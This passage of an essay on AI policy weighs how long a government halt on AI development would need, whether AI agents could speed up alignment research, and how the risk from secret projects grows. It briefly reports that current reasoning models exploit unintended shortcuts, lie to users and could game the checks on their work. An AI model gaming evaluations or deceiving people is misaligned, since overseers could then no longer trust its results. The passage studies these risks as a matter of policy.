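The length of a halt depends mostly on how long it takes to learn to control superintelligence. Some researchers hope that AI systems could do most of this work. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, since disbanded, with that aim, and Anthropic's Alignment Science team works toward it too. If these researchers are right, governments might need to halt AI development for only a few years, or might do better to let it continue until AI is good enough at alignment research and then halt it.

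The possible saving is easy to calculate but hard to predict. Suppose the work would take people N years, AI makes part of it s times faster, and a share h still has to go at human speed. The total time is

N × (h + (1 − h) ÷ s).

If people alone needed 20 years, and AI did four-fifths of the work ten times as fast, the task would take 5.6 years. If half of the work still depended on people, it would take 11 years, and even an infinitely fast AI could not reduce the total below ten years. Finke's five-year agreement would be nearly long enough in the first case and much too short in the second. Nobody knows the value of N or h.

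Scher and colleagues accept that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are today. But they call it "an irresponsible gamble" because an early AGI may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and a more capable one that could solve it would also be more dangerous if its aims were wrong. Researchers would have to trust that system or find a way to get honest work from it without trusting it. The plan therefore relies on the systems that the halt is meant to prevent, before anyone knows how to make them safe.

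This objection is strongest against a plan to keep building until AI can solve alignment, and weaker against a halt that starts now and uses existing models. MIRI's draft would leave those models running, and they already speed up research at the companies that build them. People could give these models well-defined alignment tasks without training anything larger. *A Narrow Path* would allow less of this, because its condition against AIs improving AIs would probably cover an agent with a major role in making another model safer.

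Experiments with AI agents as alignment researchers can settle only part of the dispute. If the agents beat people on a problem with a clear numerical score, they are good at searching for solutions once someone has defined success, but defining success is a large part of alignment work. A high score can also be misleading. Scher and colleagues point out that current models, especially reasoning models, tend to exploit unintended shortcuts and lie to their users, so people would have to check the agents' results by a method the agents could not game.

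A method that works on today's models may also fail on later ones. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where people might not get a second chance. To predict that a method will work at those levels, researchers would need to show that it keeps working as models become more capable, which is difficult when a ceiling forbids more capable models. Raising the ceiling in small steps would let them test this, but each step would carry some risk.

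AI agents may also advance capabilities more than safety, because checking that a model is honest is harder than checking that a program runs faster. A government that wanted automated alignment research during a halt would have to confine it to a few laboratories, with inspectors who could see what the agents were doing and keep the results out of ordinary development.

Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk considerably but might also be too short. They prefer an agreement that could last for decades, because leaders could shorten it if the problem turned out easier than expected. They add that governments would want years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power even if alignment were solved quickly.

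Scher and colleagues also recognise that a long halt gives secret projects more time to succeed. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that one did, the halt would have a 77 per cent chance of lasting five years but only a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20. Leaders might then have to choose whether to keep waiting and risk someone else's secret project succeeding, or to abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. Another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from the eventual technology by more than it raises the risk that somebody builds it in secret first.
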